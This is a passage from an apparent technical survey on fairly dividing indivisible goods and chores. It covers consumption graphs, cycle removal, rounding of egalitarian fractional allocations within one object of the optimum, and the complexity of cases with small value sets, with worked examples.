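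Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973), in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*, described the same cut-off for two people dividing goods. In one of their examples, five goods are worth 20, 60, 100, 40 and 30 to A and 20, 30, 40, 10 and 40 to B. The goal is the best outcome for A that leaves B with 70, half of B's total. Goods worth more than twice as much to A as to B go to A, and those worth less than twice as much go to B. The second good, worth exactly twice as much to A, is the only one split, with two-thirds going to A. A ends up with 180 and B with 70.

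### The consumption graph and its cycles

The consumption graph shows why one split object is enough in both examples. It has a point for every agent and every object, and a line from each object to every agent who holds a positive share of it. In the optimal allocation above, Ana has lines to all four objects and Ben has one line, to q.

A cycle in this graph is a closed loop. For example, if Ana and Ben share both p and q, the graph contains the cycle Ana–p–Ben–q–Ana. Agents on a cycle can always trade so that nobody is worse off and one of them gives up a shared object. Jacobovich and Segal-Halevi use such trades to remove all the cycles in two stages.

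In the initial stage, if one holder of a shared object values it at zero or below and another values it at zero or above, the first holder gives their share to the second, and neither is worse off. After this stage, the holders of any object still shared either all like it or all dislike it.

Suppose Ana and Ben start with half of everything, for totals of 5 and 2.5. In the first stage, Ben gives his half of s to Ana, which raises their totals to 5.5 and 3.5. They still share p, q and r. For each point Ana gains by taking some of p, Ben loses 6/8 of a point, and for each point she gives back through q, he gains 7/5. Trading in this direction therefore leaves Ana's total unchanged and raises Ben's by 0.65 for each point she gains and gives back. Trading in the opposite direction would lower Ben's total by the same amount.

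They keep trading until one of them runs out of an object. Ana gives Ben her half of q, worth 2.5 to her, and gets 5/16 of p, which is worth the same to her. Ben's value rises from 3.5 to 5.125, and the line between Ana and q disappears. But p and r still form a cycle, so they trade again. Ana takes Ben's remaining 3/16 of p and gives him 3/8 of r.

| | Ana's shares of p, q, r, s | Ana's total | Ben's total |
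|---|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| After Ben gives up s | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| After trading p and q | 13/16, 0, 1/2, 1 | 5.5 | 5.125 |
| After trading p and r | 1, 0, 7/8, 1 | 5.5 | 6.25 |

Only r is now shared, and no cycle is left.

Longer cycles work the same way. Suppose Ana and Ben share one object, Ben and Cara another, and Cara and Ana a third. Ben gains a point from Ana through the object they share, Cara makes up Ana's loss through the object those two share, and Ben makes up Cara's loss through the remaining object. Ana and Cara have the same totals as before, and Ben has gained one point minus what he lost in the last step. If that is negative, reversing every transfer makes it positive. The trade only moves shares between people who already hold part of the object, so it never adds a line to the graph, and each round removes at least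 one. A graph with n agents and m objects has at most nm lines, so the process ends within nm rounds.

Removing cycles never lowers anyone's total, but it doesn't make a wasteful allocation efficient. In the last row of the table, Ana could still take the remaining eighth of r in return for a tenth of q, which would leave her total at 5.5 and raise Ben's to 6.3. The basic procedure misses this trade because Ben holds all of q, so q isn't on any cycle. A more elaborate version by Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi also looks for trades in objects that only one of the agents holds, and it always ends with a fractionally Pareto-optimal allocation. Jacobovich and Segal-Halevi can use the basic procedure because their second program has already removed the waste.

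### At most n − 1 shared objects

We can build the consumption graph from its n + m points by adding the lines one at a time. If the finished graph has no cycles, each line joins two separate pieces, so the number of pieces falls by one each time. At least one piece must remain, so there are at most n + m − 1 lines. Each object has one line to its first holder, which accounts for m of them and leaves at most n − 1 for additional holders. Each shared object has at least one of these additional lines, so at most n − 1 objects are shared.

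The bound doesn't depend on the number of objects. If ten soldiers divide 200 duties, at most nine need to be shared, and each of the others goes to a single soldier. The bound can't be lowered in general. When n agents divide n − 1 identical goods equally, each gets (n − 1)/n of a good, so nobody can have a whole one and all n − 1 goods must be shared.

Segal-Halevi (2019), in *Fair Division with Bounded Sharing*, gets the same number by counting equations instead of using graphs. A linear program maximises one agent's total while holding the other agents' totals fixed. It has m equations for the objects and n − 1 for the agents. A linear program with k equations has an optimal solution with at most k non-zero variables, so some optimal solution has at most m + n − 1 non-zero shares. Each of the m objects needs one holder, which leaves at most n − 1 shares for additional holders. If the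 last agent must keep exactly the old total rather than at least that much, the bound on additional holders becomes n, and some instances need all n.

In practice a solver may make the trading unnecessary. The simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, always returns a corner of the set of feasible solutions, meaning one that is not the average of two others. Aziz, Moulin and Sandomirskiy (2019), in *A polynomial-time algorithm for computing a Pareto optimal and almost proportional allocation*, point out that a corner can't contain a cycle. If it did, the agents could make a small trade around the cycle in either direction. Neither trade can help one agent without hurting another, because the allocation is fractionally Pareto-optimal, and since the two trades have opposite effects, neither changes anyone's total. Both resulting allocations are therefore feasible in the second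 program, and the original is their average, so it can't be a corner.

This argument needs the second program because, in the example with Cara, the wasteful division of p and q is a corner of the first program and contains the cycle Ana–p–Ben–q. The simplex method is fast in practice but can take exponential time in the worst case. Interior-point methods have better worst-case guarantees, but Segal-Halevi warns that they may return a solution from the middle of the optimal set, with many objects shared. Removing the cycles afterwards fixes this.

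Deciding who gets each of the few shared objects may not produce an optimal allocation of whole objects, because the objects that nobody shares may also be assigned to the wrong agents. For example, two identical agents who divide goods worth 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 can reach 13 each if one of them gets 3, 4, 5 and a sixth of the 6. If either agent then gets the whole 6, the smaller total is at most 12, although a different split of whole goods gives both of them 13.

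### Sharing the last few objects

Agents can sometimes share the objects that the program's solution divides, instead of rounding the solution to whole objects. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi mention partners who own a shop jointly and people who take turns living in a house. They argue that sharing suits valuable objects best, since two siblings dividing three houses are unlikely to accept a result that is fair up to one house.

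A fractional allocation is only practical if the particular object it divides can be split. If q is a single weekend pass, Ana can't use a sixth of it. But r, cleaning the latrines, is easy to split by days. Starting from the best whole allocation, Ben could do a fifth of the cleaning, which would give both of them 5.8. This allocation isn't fractionally Pareto-optimal, but it is only a thirtieth of a point below the optimum.

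Sharing an object may also reduce its value, because managing a shared object takes effort. If Ana keeps p, r and s, and splitting q makes each part worth only a fraction c of what it would otherwise be, the best equal total is 35(1 + c)/12. This exceeds the 5 that Ana gets without sharing only if c is above 5/7, so it is better to leave q whole if splitting it wastes more than two-sevenths of its value. With such losses, an agent's total is no longer a linear function of the shares, so the two programs no longer apply.

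People often need to share less than the bound allows if they only want to reach a threshold. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi looked for allocations that were both proportional and fractionally Pareto-optimal in 391 real problems from the website Spliddit, each with two to four people and at most ten goods. About half of the two-person problems had such an allocation with no sharing. Fewer than 20% of the three-person problems and fewer than 5% of the four-person ones needed the full n − 1 sharings, counting one for each holder of a good beyond the first.

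The egalitarian optimum offers fewer ways to avoid splitting objects. Ana and Ben can each have half of their own totals, 5 for Ana and 2.5 for Ben, without splitting anything, but only one allocation gives both of them 35/6, and it splits q. Bogomolnaia and colleagues show that when the objects are all goods or all chores, for almost all valuations, each efficient combination of values that people can receive comes from only one allocation.

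Finding the fewest sharings can be hard. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi give a polynomial-time algorithm for a fixed number of agents when the allocation must be fractionally Pareto-optimal and no two agents have the same ratio of values for two different objects. The problem is NP-hard when agents are identical, by the usual reduction from Partition. Segal-Halevi shows that without the efficiency requirement, it is NP-hard even for two agents with different valuations.

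A looser approach allows more sharing than the bound requires. Salavcova, Černý and Biswas (2026), in *Maximin Share Guarantees via Limited Cost-Sensitive Sharing*, consider laboratory equipment that researchers use in time slots. If the number of agents, n, is even and n/2 of them may share each good, everyone can get their maximin share. The agents form pairs, and each pair divides all the goods between its two members. Every good has n/2 users, who each get an equal fraction of its value. This method doesn't require comparing one agent's values with another's, but when there are more than two agents, they have to share every good.

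A split object can also be handled with chance or money. Weinstein and Zeckhauser treat a share as a probability, so Ana and Ben could roll a die and let Ana have q on a six. Each would have an expected total of 35/6, but the actual totals would be either 10 for Ana and 0 for Ben or 5 for Ana and 7 for Ben, and Ben might consider the first result unfair even though the die was fair. Selling the object avoids that risk. Feige and Gafni (2026), in *Fair Allocation with Optional Selling*, give the example of a divorcing couple whose only property is a house. They can sell it and split the proceeds. However, an object may be worth much more to the people dividing it than it would sell for.

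For chores, an outside party can pay compensation instead. *Proportional and Pareto-Optimal Allocation of Chores with Subsidy* (2025) starts from a fractional allocation without cycles, assigns each shared chore to one of its holders, and makes up the losses in money. If no chore costs anyone more than one unit, these losses total at most n/3 − 1/6 units for n agents, or about 3.2 for ten, however many chores there are.

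## Rounding to an allocation within one object of the optimum

Once the consumption graph of the fractional optimum has no cycles, agents share at most n − 1 objects, and rounding must give each of these entirely to one agent. If one agent shares five goods with five different people, a careless assignment could give all five to the others. Jacobovich and Segal-Halevi assign the shared objects in an order determined by the graph, so that no agent loses more than one good or gains more than one chore.

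### Working inwards from the leaves

A leaf is an agent or an object with exactly one line left in the graph. A graph without cycles always has a leaf as long as it has any lines. The algorithm picks any leaf, settles it, deletes it and repeats. There are three cases:

- If the leaf is an object, only one agent still holds it. That agent keeps all of it, and the object leaves the graph.
- If the leaf is an agent whose last object is a good shared with others, the agent gives their share to one of the other holders and leaves. The good stays in the graph.
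- If the leaf is an agent whose last object is a chore shared with others, the agent takes on the whole chore, and the agent and the chore both leave.

An agent who holds all of their last object keeps it, and an agent with no remaining lines leaves. No object can be a good for one of its holders and a chore for another, because the first stage of cycle removal rules that out.

In the third case, the algorithm must remove the chore from the graph along with the agent. Jacobovich and Segal-Halevi's pseudocode removes only the agent, which can break the guarantee. Suppose Cara splits three chores half and half, one each with Dan, Eva and Finn, and everyone values each chore at −1. Cara's fractional total is −1.5, so she should get at least −2.5. Dan is a leaf and takes the first chore. If that chore stays in the graph, its only remaining line goes to Cara, so it becomes a leaf and the first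 rule gives it to her. The same can happen with the other two chores, leaving Cara with all three and a total of −3. If the algorithm removes each chore with the agent who takes it, Cara gets at most one. The published proof needs this correction because it assumes that an object that has become a leaf already belongs entirely to its one remaining holder.

Rounding is fast because each step deletes at least one of the n + m points. Ten soldiers with 200 duties, for example, need at most 210 steps. Solving the linear programs and removing the cycles takes nearly all the computing time.

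### Why nobody loses more than one object

Let Y be the fractional allocation and Z the allocation that the algorithm gradually changes. The proof relies on the invariant that each agent's total in Z is at least their total in Y while the agent remains in the graph.

This is true at the start, when Z and Y are the same, and no step lowers the total of an agent who stays in the graph. When an object is removed as a leaf, its last holder already has all of it, since everyone who left earlier gave their share to someone still in the graph, so no total changes. When an agent leaves and gives up a good, the remaining holders keep their shares and one of them gets more. When an agent leaves with a chore, the remaining holders no longer have to do any of it.

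An agent can therefore lose only in the step in which they leave. In that step they either give up their share of one good or take on the rest of one chore, and nothing changes their bundle afterwards. For every agent i,

i's total in Z ≥ i's total in Y − the largest |u(i, o)| over all objects o

Every total in Y is at least the fractional optimum z, and z is at least the egalitarian value E. So everyone ends up with at least E minus the absolute value of one object.

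The proof gives a slightly stronger guarantee than the formula. An agent who leaves was sharing their last object with someone, so they give up less than a whole good or take on less than a whole chore. The loss also depends only on shared objects, so an agent who shares none loses nothing, however large their objects are.

### Why the result is still efficient

A fractionally Pareto-optimal allocation maximises a weighted sum of the agents' total values for some positive weights, so the agents who share an object all have the highest weighted value for it. The rounding gives each object to an agent who already held part of it, which keeps the weighted sum at its maximum. The rounded allocation is therefore also fractionally Pareto-optimal.

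Jacobovich and Segal-Halevi take this argument from Aziz and colleagues, who also explain why to secure efficiency before rounding. If one starts instead with a fair allocation of whole objects, it is computationally hard in general to find another whole-object allocation that improves on it, and an improvement that hurts nobody can still violate a fairness property such as proportionality up to one object.

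### Rounding Ana and Ben's allocation

In the fractional optimum, Ana holds p, r, s and a sixth of q, Ben holds the other five-sixths of q, and each has 35/6, or about 5.83. Objects p, r and s are leaves, so they go to Ana and leave the graph. The remaining graph is Ana–q–Ben, in which both agents are leaves. The result depends on which of them the algorithm removes first:

| First agent to leave | Ana gets | Ben gets | Totals | 7 × Ana's total + 5 × Ben's |
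|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | p, r, s | q | 5 and 7 | 70 |
| Ben | p, q, r, s | nothing | 10 and 0 | 70 |

If Ana leaves first, she gives up her sixth of q and loses 5/6 of a point. If Ben leaves first, he gives up his five-sixths of q, which is everything he had. Both results are efficient because their weighted sums, shown in the last column, equal the maximum of 70.

Both also satisfy the bound. Ana's largest value is 8 and Ben's is 7, so the guarantee allows totals as low as −2.17 for Ana and −1.17 for Ben. This is a weak guarantee, since they could have had 5 and 7. But if ten soldiers divide 200 duties, each worth between −5 and 5 points, and z is 60, then every soldier gets at least 55.

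After the algorithm has run, the officer can often bound the distance from the optimum more tightly than the guarantee does, because E lies between the smallest total achieved and z. For Ana and Ben, E is at most 5.83, and it must be a whole number because all the values are, so it is at most 5. The allocation in the first row reaches 5, so it is optimal, and the officer doesn't need to check the other fifteen.

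The algorithm may pick any leaf, and its guarantee doesn't depend on the choice, but the result does. Aziz and colleagues, whose rounding has similar freedom, left open how to pick the best result. If "best" means making the smallest total as high as possible, a direct method finds the best way to assign the shared objects to their holders. It fixes a target T, chooses one agent in each connected piece of the graph as its root, and works up from the bottom. A shared good moves up to the agent above it unless an agent below needs it to reach T. A shared chore stays below if an agent there can take it and still have at least T; otherwise it moves up. If any agent still has less than T, no assignment of the shared objects to their holders reaches the target. Repeating this with different targets finds the highest feasible one.

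For Ana and Ben, this picks the first row. The allocation stays efficient because objects still go only to their holders, and its smallest total is at least as high as under any order of leaves. However, an agent who is well above the minimum may now lose several shared goods. The method can also fail to reach E because it moves only the shared objects.

### Some loss is unavoidable

Suppose Cara and Dan both value a single good at 10. The fractional optimum gives each of them half, worth 5, but if the good stays whole, one of them gets nothing and loses that half. With ten agents and nine identical goods, each agent gets nine-tenths of a good in the fractional optimum, but someone gets nothing in any whole allocation. When there is one fewer good than agents, this unavoidable loss approaches one full object as the number of agents grows. No algorithm can therefore guarantee that every agent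 loses at most some fixed fraction of an object smaller than one.

In these examples rounding loses nothing, since E itself is zero and the whole allocation attains it. But rounding can fall almost a full object short of E. Lenstra, Shmoys and Tardos give an example in *Approximation Algorithms for Scheduling Unrelated Parallel Machines*. With ten identical machines, their example has 91 jobs, one that takes ten hours and 90 that take one hour each. The best schedule puts the long job on one machine and ten short jobs on each of the other nine, and finishes in ten hours. A linear program may instead put nine short jobs and a tenth of the long one on every machine, which also takes ten hours. Whichever machine then gets the whole long job needs nineteen hours.

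### From one object to a ratio

Nineteen hours is still less than twice the optimum. For chores, an allocation within one object of the optimum is always within a factor of 2 of it, if the algorithm first excludes some pairings of agents and chores.

As in the scheduling algorithm, no agent may take a chore whose burden on that agent alone exceeds B, the optimal burden. Nobody holds such a chore in an egalitarian allocation, so the restriction doesn't change the optimum. Rounding then adds at most B to each agent's burden, which was at most B before. The algorithm doesn't know B, but it can find a suitable limit by binary search. If giving each chore to the agent who finds it least burdensome makes the largest burden t, the optimum for n agents is between t/n and t.

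Without the restriction, the ratio can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose a single chore is a burden of 1 to Cara and 100 to Dan. In the fractional optimum, Dan does 1/101 of it and Cara does the rest, so both have a burden slightly below 1. If Dan is the first leaf, Dan gets the whole chore and a burden of 100. This satisfies the additive guarantee, because the chore is one object, but it is a hundred times the optimal burden. With a limit of 1, only Cara may do the chore. However, the efficiency result then covers only allocations that obey the restriction.

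The corresponding trick for goods is to cap their values at the target T. A good worth more than T can count as exactly T because either amount satisfies its holder, so capping doesn't change whether everyone can reach T. However, an agent who had T and loses one object may be left with T − T = 0, whereas an agent with a burden of T who gains one chore has at worst T + T. The loss is always a little less than a full object, so everyone ends up above zero, but not by any fixed fraction of T.

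Feige's *On Allocations that Maximize Fairness* also notes that the additive guarantee for goods is vacuous in the hard instances, where the optimum is no larger than the largest single value. The guarantee does give a good ratio when all goods are small. For example, if no good is worth more than a tenth of E to anyone, every agent gets at least nine-tenths of E.

Neither trick works for mixtures of goods and chores. In the example where two identical agents divide objects worth 2, 4, 6, 8, −9 and −9, each can reach a total of 1. If the algorithm forbade chores with a burden above 1, it could not assign either chore, and if it capped each good's value at 1, the goods could not offset the chores. Each agent needs large objects that nearly cancel, so a single object can change an agent's total by much more than 1. The additive guarantee still holds, but it can't yield a general ratio, since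 the reduction from Partition rules out every finite factor unless P = NP.

### Three earlier rounding methods

Earlier methods for chores, goods and proportional shares use the same idea, which is easiest to see in a rooted graph. If each connected piece is drawn with one agent at the top as its root, every other agent has exactly one object directly above them. Each shared good goes to the agent above it, and each shared chore goes to one of the agents below it. An agent gets all the shared goods directly below them and none of the shared chores there, so only the object above can make them worse off. They may lose it if it is a good or have to take it if it is a chore. This gives a second proof of the one-object bound.

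Lenstra and colleagues used the rule for chores. Their theorem allows a separate deadline for each machine and a common limit t on the length of any single job. If a fractional schedule meets all the deadlines, there is a schedule that splits no job and in which every machine finishes at most t hours late. They round a corner solution of their linear program, and its graph has at most one cycle in each connected piece. Jobs and machines alternate around a cycle, so each job on it can go to the next machine along. The rest of the graph has no cycles, and each remaining split job goes to a machine below it. Jacobovich and Segal-Halevi remove the cycles before rounding, so they only have to deal with leaves. Their allocation is also efficient, which the scheduling theorem doesn't guarantee.

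*Allocating indivisible goods* (Bezáková and Dani, 2005) adapted this method to goods. According to Jacobovich and Segal-Halevi, its graph could also contain a cycle, and the paper changed the rounding slightly to get an additive guarantee against the fractional optimum. Bamas and colleagues list this result as a parallel to the one for chores, since both lose at most the largest single value, though only the bound for chores translates into a ratio.

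Aziz and colleagues sought proportional allocations of mixtures of goods and chores. Each agent i may have a different entitlement b_i, such as 60% for one business partner and 40% for the other. The algorithm first gives every agent the fraction b_i of every object, then uses trades to make the allocation efficient and remove the cycles. Rounding starts at a root agent, who takes all the goods they share and passes each shared chore to another agent who holds part of it. Their neighbours then do the same with whatever they still share, and the process continues outwards in the order set by a queue. Because there are no cycles, at most one earlier agent can have taken a good from any given agent or passed them a chore, so everyone ends up within one object of their entitlement. The allocation is also fractionally Pareto-optimal.

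This version has a theoretical advantage because it never solves a linear program, and its number of arithmetic steps depends only on the numbers of agents and objects, not on how many digits the values have. The rounding by Jacobovich and Segal-Halevi is simpler. It uses one loop, while the one by Aziz and colleagues uses two loops and a queue.

The rounding also works from other starting allocations, so the egalitarian guarantee comes from the choice of starting allocation rather than from the rounding. If the rounding starts from an efficient allocation that gives everyone at least 1/n of their value for all the objects, the result is proportional up to one object. For goods, rounding the fractional allocation that maximises the product of the totals keeps everyone within one object of their total in that allocation.

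### Errors smaller than one object

If all agents have the same valuation, as with identical machines, Buchem and colleagues get closer to the optimum, within ε times the longest job for any fixed ε > 0. They keep the exact job lengths, because small rounding errors on hundreds of jobs can add up to more than the longest job, and sort the jobs into 1/ε classes of similar length. A stronger relaxation requires each machine to receive a whole number of jobs from each class, although machines may still share individual jobs. To get a real schedule, the algorithm fills the places with whole jobs and repeatedly swaps two jobs of the same class between machines. Each swap changes a machine's total by at most ε times the longest job, so the process can stop close to the target.

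Later schemes also assume identical agents. *Exact and Approximate High-Multiplicity Scheduling on Identical Machines* (2024) treats the same scheduling objectives and builds on the scheme by Buchem and colleagues. The scheme in *An Additive Approximation Scheme for the Nash Social Welfare Maximization* (2022) is for goods and maximizes the product of the totals instead. None of these results is stated for mixtures, but turning chores into goods extends the scheme by Buchem and colleagues to mixtures with two identical agents. Their swaps depend only on differences in length within a class, so the method seems to extend to mixtures with more identical agents too. In their October 2026 overview of earlier work, Vu and colleagues list exact algorithms and hardness results for mixtures but no additive scheme.

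Buchem and colleagues note that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error below a third of the largest object when agents have different valuations. For goods, the matching puzzle with values 0, 1 and 2 raises this bound to a half, because an error below 1 would be enough to tell an optimum of 2 from an optimum of 1.

Reducing the loss even slightly below one object would be a major result, because it would give a constant-factor approximation for goods of arbitrary value, which nobody has found. If an algorithm for goods always lost at most 99% of the largest value, then capping values at the target T would leave everyone with at least T − 0.99T = 0.01T. The same holds for an algorithm for mixtures, since an instance with only goods is a special case.

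For chores, the threshold is half an object. Suppose an algorithm always found an allocation whose largest burden exceeded the optimum by at most 40% of the largest chore. To test a limit T, we could replace every burden above T with 1.7T. If the optimum is at most T, the algorithm returns burdens of at most T + 0.4 × 1.7T = 1.68T. This is less than 1.7T, so nobody receives a chore whose burden for them was changed. The allocation is therefore within a factor of 1.68 of T, whereas nobody has yet proved a constant factor below 2.

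## When every value comes from a small set

The reduction from Partition needs large numbers, so it doesn't apply when every object is worth one of two or three fixed small integers. Such values arise naturally because people find it easier to mark each duty "like", "don't mind" or "dislike" than to score it. The remaining difficulty comes from who wants which object, and whether an efficient algorithm can solve the problem depends on the particular integers.

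Only the ratios between the values matter, so −4, 0 and 6 give the same problem as −2, 0 and 3. The sets below are in lowest terms, meaning no integer above 1 divides every value in a set.

### Easy sets and hard sets

For goods, Vu and colleagues credit Daniel Golovin with the algorithm for values 0 and c, and Cousins, Viswanathan and Zick with the one for values 1 and q. *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular*, also by Cousins, Viswanathan and Zick, covers most mixtures with one positive and one negative value. For chores, Fitzsimmons and colleagues note that earlier work on scheduling, by Lenstra and colleagues in 1990 and by Chakrabarty, Khanna and Li in 2015, had already settled every case.

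| | Values, in lowest terms | Finding the exact optimum | Who showed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | 0 and c | polynomial time | Golovin |
| | 1 and q | polynomial time | Cousins, Viswanathan and Zick |
| | 2 and q, with q odd | polynomial time | Vu and colleagues |
| | p and q, with 3 ≤ p < q | NP-hard | Vu and colleagues |
| | any three values | NP-hard | Fitzsimmons and colleagues |
| Chores | −1 and 0 | polynomial time | immediate |
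| | −2 and −1, with or without 0 | polynomial time | Lenstra and colleagues |
| | any other two or three values | NP-hard | Lenstra and colleagues; Chakrabarty, Khanna and Li |
| Mixtures | −1 and c, with or without 0 | polynomial time | *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* |
| | −2 and c, with c odd, with or without 0 | polynomial time | Vu and colleagues |
| | −p and c, with p ≥ 3, with or without 0 | NP-hard | *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* |
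| | −2, −1 and 1 | polynomial time | the token argument below |
| | any other two negative values and a positive one | NP-hard | Fitzsimmons and colleagues |
| | one negative value and two positive ones | NP-hard | Fitzsimmons and colleagues |

When every value is −1 or 0, the problem is easy to solve. Each chore that some agent values at 0 goes to such an agent, and the agents split the remaining chores as evenly as possible. Allowing 0 alongside −2 and −1 adds little difficulty, because the chores that some agent values at 0 can be assigned the same way, leaving only values of −2 and −1.

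For sets of two values, the table shows that an exact optimum can be found in polynomial time when the lower value is from −2 to 2, and is NP-hard to find otherwise. The lower value matters because, once the number of higher-valued objects an agent has is known, dividing by the lower value gives the number of other objects that agent needs or can bear. Division by 1 leaves no remainder, and division by 2 leaves a remainder of 0 or 1, which an algorithm can track. Division by 3 or more leaves remainders that can encode an NP-hard problem.

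### Counting how many chores each agent can absorb

*The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* left the case of values −2, 0 and c open, and Fitzsimmons and colleagues conjectured that an efficient algorithm exists. Vu and colleagues found one that allows each agent to have their own values −p, 0 and c, as long as p is 1 or 2 and c is a positive integer.

The algorithm finds the egalitarian value by binary search over a target T for the smallest total.

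The first step allocates the objects that cause no conflict. Each object that some agent wants goes to an agent who wants it, and each remaining object that some agent values at zero goes to such an agent. This leaves only the H universal chores, which every agent values negatively.

An agent with g goods and h universal chores then has a total of c·g − p·h. The most chores that this agent can absorb while keeping at least T is

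f(g) = (c·g − T) / p, rounded down

as long as c·g is at least T. The target is within reach exactly when one can give every wanted object to somebody who wants it in such a way that

- every agent's goods alone are worth at least T to them
- the numbers f(g), added up over all agents, come to at least H

Both conditions are necessary because chores never raise a total and every chore must go to someone. They are also sufficient, since the agents can take the universal chores in any order until their capacity runs out.

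When p is 1 and all agents have the same c, nothing needs rounding. With n agents and G wanted objects, the capacities add up to c·G − n·T, whoever gets which object. The egalitarian value is therefore the largest T for which n·T is at most c·G − H and every agent can have goods worth at least T. An ordinary matching algorithm can check the last condition. (The 2023 algorithm for these values finds a leximin allocation, which takes more work, by passing objects along chains of agents.)

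When p is 2, rounding can waste a point. Suppose an agent has values −2, 0 and 3 and the target is 3. Two goods are worth 6, which is 3 points above the target. The agent can take one chore, which uses 2 of those points, but the remaining point is not enough to offset another. With three goods, the agent is 6 points above the target and can take three chores with no points left over. The total capacity for chores now depends on how many agents waste a point, so it matters who gets which object.

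### Correcting for parity

An agent with p = 2 wastes a point exactly when c·g − T is odd. If c is even, this depends only on T, so the assignment does not affect it. If c is odd, the agent wastes a point when one of g and T is odd and the other is even.

Vu and colleagues double all the capacities to get rid of the fractions. Give each agent a weight, which is 2c if p = 1 and c if p = 2. Define the score of an assignment as follows:

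score = (the sum, over all wanted objects, of the holder's weight) − (the number of agents with p = 2 and odd c whose g differs from T in parity)

Twice the total capacity then equals the score minus a constant. The constant includes 2T for each agent with p = 1 and T for each agent with p = 2. If T is odd, it also includes 1 for each agent with p = 2 and even c. So the target is achievable exactly when some assignment that gives everyone enough goods has a score of at least 2H plus the constant.

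The first part of the score is easy to maximise because each object contributes separately, but the penalty is harder to handle because it depends on an agent's whole bundle.

### A matching that detects odd numbers

A perfect matching in a graph is a set of edges that covers every vertex exactly once. Each edge covers two vertices, so a group with an odd number of vertices must have at least one matching edge to a vertex outside it. The algorithm assigns a penalty of 1 to that edge.

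For a given target, let L be the smallest number of goods worth at least T to an agent, or 0 if T is negative, and let d be the number of objects the agent wants. The graph contains:

- a vertex for every wanted object
- a port for every pair of an agent and an object that this agent wants, with an edge to the object that carries the agent's weight
- d − L spare vertices for each agent, with edges to all of that agent's ports and to each other
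- an extra spare for each agent with p = 2 and odd c, if L and T differ in parity, with edges to that agent's other spares but to none of the ports
- a parity vertex for each agent, with edges to all of that agent's spares, which have weight −1 if p = 2 and c is odd
- edges between all the parity vertices, and one further vertex among them if the graph would otherwise have an odd number of vertices

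All edges without a stated weight have weight 0.

A perfect matching pairs every object with one port, and the port's owner receives the object. It pairs each remaining port with one of its owner's spares. An agent's ports can be paired with only d − L spares, so at most d − L of those ports go without an object, and the agent receives at least L goods.

The spares not matched to a port are then matched with each other. If their number is odd, one is left over and must be matched to the parity vertex, with a penalty of 1. Their number is g − L without the extra spare and g − L + 1 with it. The extra spare is present exactly when L and T differ in parity, so in both cases the number is odd exactly when g and T differ in parity. The agents for whom g and T differ in parity are the ones who waste a point, and the weight of the matching equals the score.

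Standard polynomial-time algorithms can find a perfect matching of maximum weight. The graph stays manageable, with at most about 4,200 vertices for ten soldiers and 200 duties, and binary search needs only a few such graphs.

### A worked instance with values −2, 0 and 3

Vu and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with two agents and four objects. With Cara and Dan as the agents, the values are:

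| | o1 | o2 | o3 | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 3 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Dan | 3 | −2 | 3 | −2 |

Only Cara wants o2 and only Dan wants o3, which leaves o1 and the universal chore h to allocate. If the same agent gets both, that agent's total is 4 and the other's is 3. If one gets o1 and the other takes h, the totals are 6 and 1. The egalitarian value is therefore 3. It can't be higher because there are only three wanted objects, so one of the two agents gets at most one good, worth 3.

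The algorithm reaches the same answer by testing targets. Suppose Cara has two goods and Dan has one:

| Target T | Goods each agent needs | Chores Cara can absorb | Chores Dan can absorb | Score | 2H + constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | not applicable | not applicable | none | 10 |

Each object contributes 3 to the score, for a sum of 9, but one agent wastes a point at both T = 2 and T = 3, which leaves 8. At T = 2 this agent is Dan, who has one good worth 3 and so one point to spare. At T = 3 it is Cara, who has three points to spare but can use only two. A score of 8 is just enough at T = 3. At T = 4 each agent would need two goods, and there are only three.

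For T = 3, the graph has three object vertices and four ports. Each agent wants two objects and needs one, so each has one spare. L and T are both odd, so there are no extra spares. Two parity vertices and one further vertex bring the total to twelve. The best matching pairs o1 and o2 with Cara's two ports, and o3 with one of Dan's. Dan's other port, for o1, pairs with Dan's spare. Cara's spare can then pair only with Cara's parity vertex, which subtracts 1 from the weight. Dan's parity vertex pairs with the further vertex. The total weight is 3 + 3 + 3 − 1 = 8.

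For T = 4 neither agent has a spare, so one of the four ports stays uncovered and there is no perfect matching.

### Why the difficulty starts at three

The role of p is clearest when the values balance exactly. Suppose every agent values each object at −p or c, where p and c have no common factor and c·G = p·H. Even if every wanted object goes to someone who wants it, the agents' totals sum to only zero. So the egalitarian value is at most zero, and it equals zero only if every agent's total is zero.

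An agent with k goods and l chores has a total of zero when

c·k = p·l

Since p and c have no common factor, p must divide k. Each agent's goods can therefore be split into groups of p, and each group offsets c chores. The problem is then to decide whether the wanted objects can be divided into groups of p so that each group is wanted in full by some agent.

For p = 1 this is trivial. For p = 2, one can draw an edge between two objects whenever some agent wants both, then look for a perfect matching of the objects. For p = 3, one has to choose permitted triples so that each object is in exactly one of them. This problem is NP-hard, and the puzzle about singers, guitarists and drummers is a special case.

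The hardness proof in *The Good, the Bad and the Submodular* starts from a version of the puzzle with *p* kinds of musician, *a* of each kind, and a list of bands with one member of every kind. Every musician becomes an object, and every band becomes an agent that values its own members at *c* and everything else at −*p*. The proof adds *a*·*c* universal chores, so the agents' total values can't sum to more than zero. Each agent wants exactly *p* objects, so if every agent has a total value of zero, each holds either all of the objects it wants or none of them. The bands that hold their members then include every musician exactly once, which solves the puzzle.

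With values −3 and 1, the three trios from the earlier puzzle share six musicians and two chores. No two of the trios cover all six musicians, so the egalitarian value must be below zero. It is −1, which the following allocation achieves. Trio 1 takes its three members and a chore, for a total of 0. Trio 2 takes Hal, Eli and a chore, for −1, and trio 3 gets Bea, for 1.

For p = 2 the bands are duos, and finding duos that cover everyone is a matching problem that can be solved quickly. The construction still works, but it no longer proves hardness. The condition that p and c have no common factor is also necessary. For example, the values −4 and 2 reduce to −2 and 1, so two goods are enough to offset a chore and the construction does not force groups of four.

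The theorem is about leximin allocations, but its proof depends only on whether the smallest total can reach zero, so it also applies to the egalitarian value.

### The conflict over values −2 and 1

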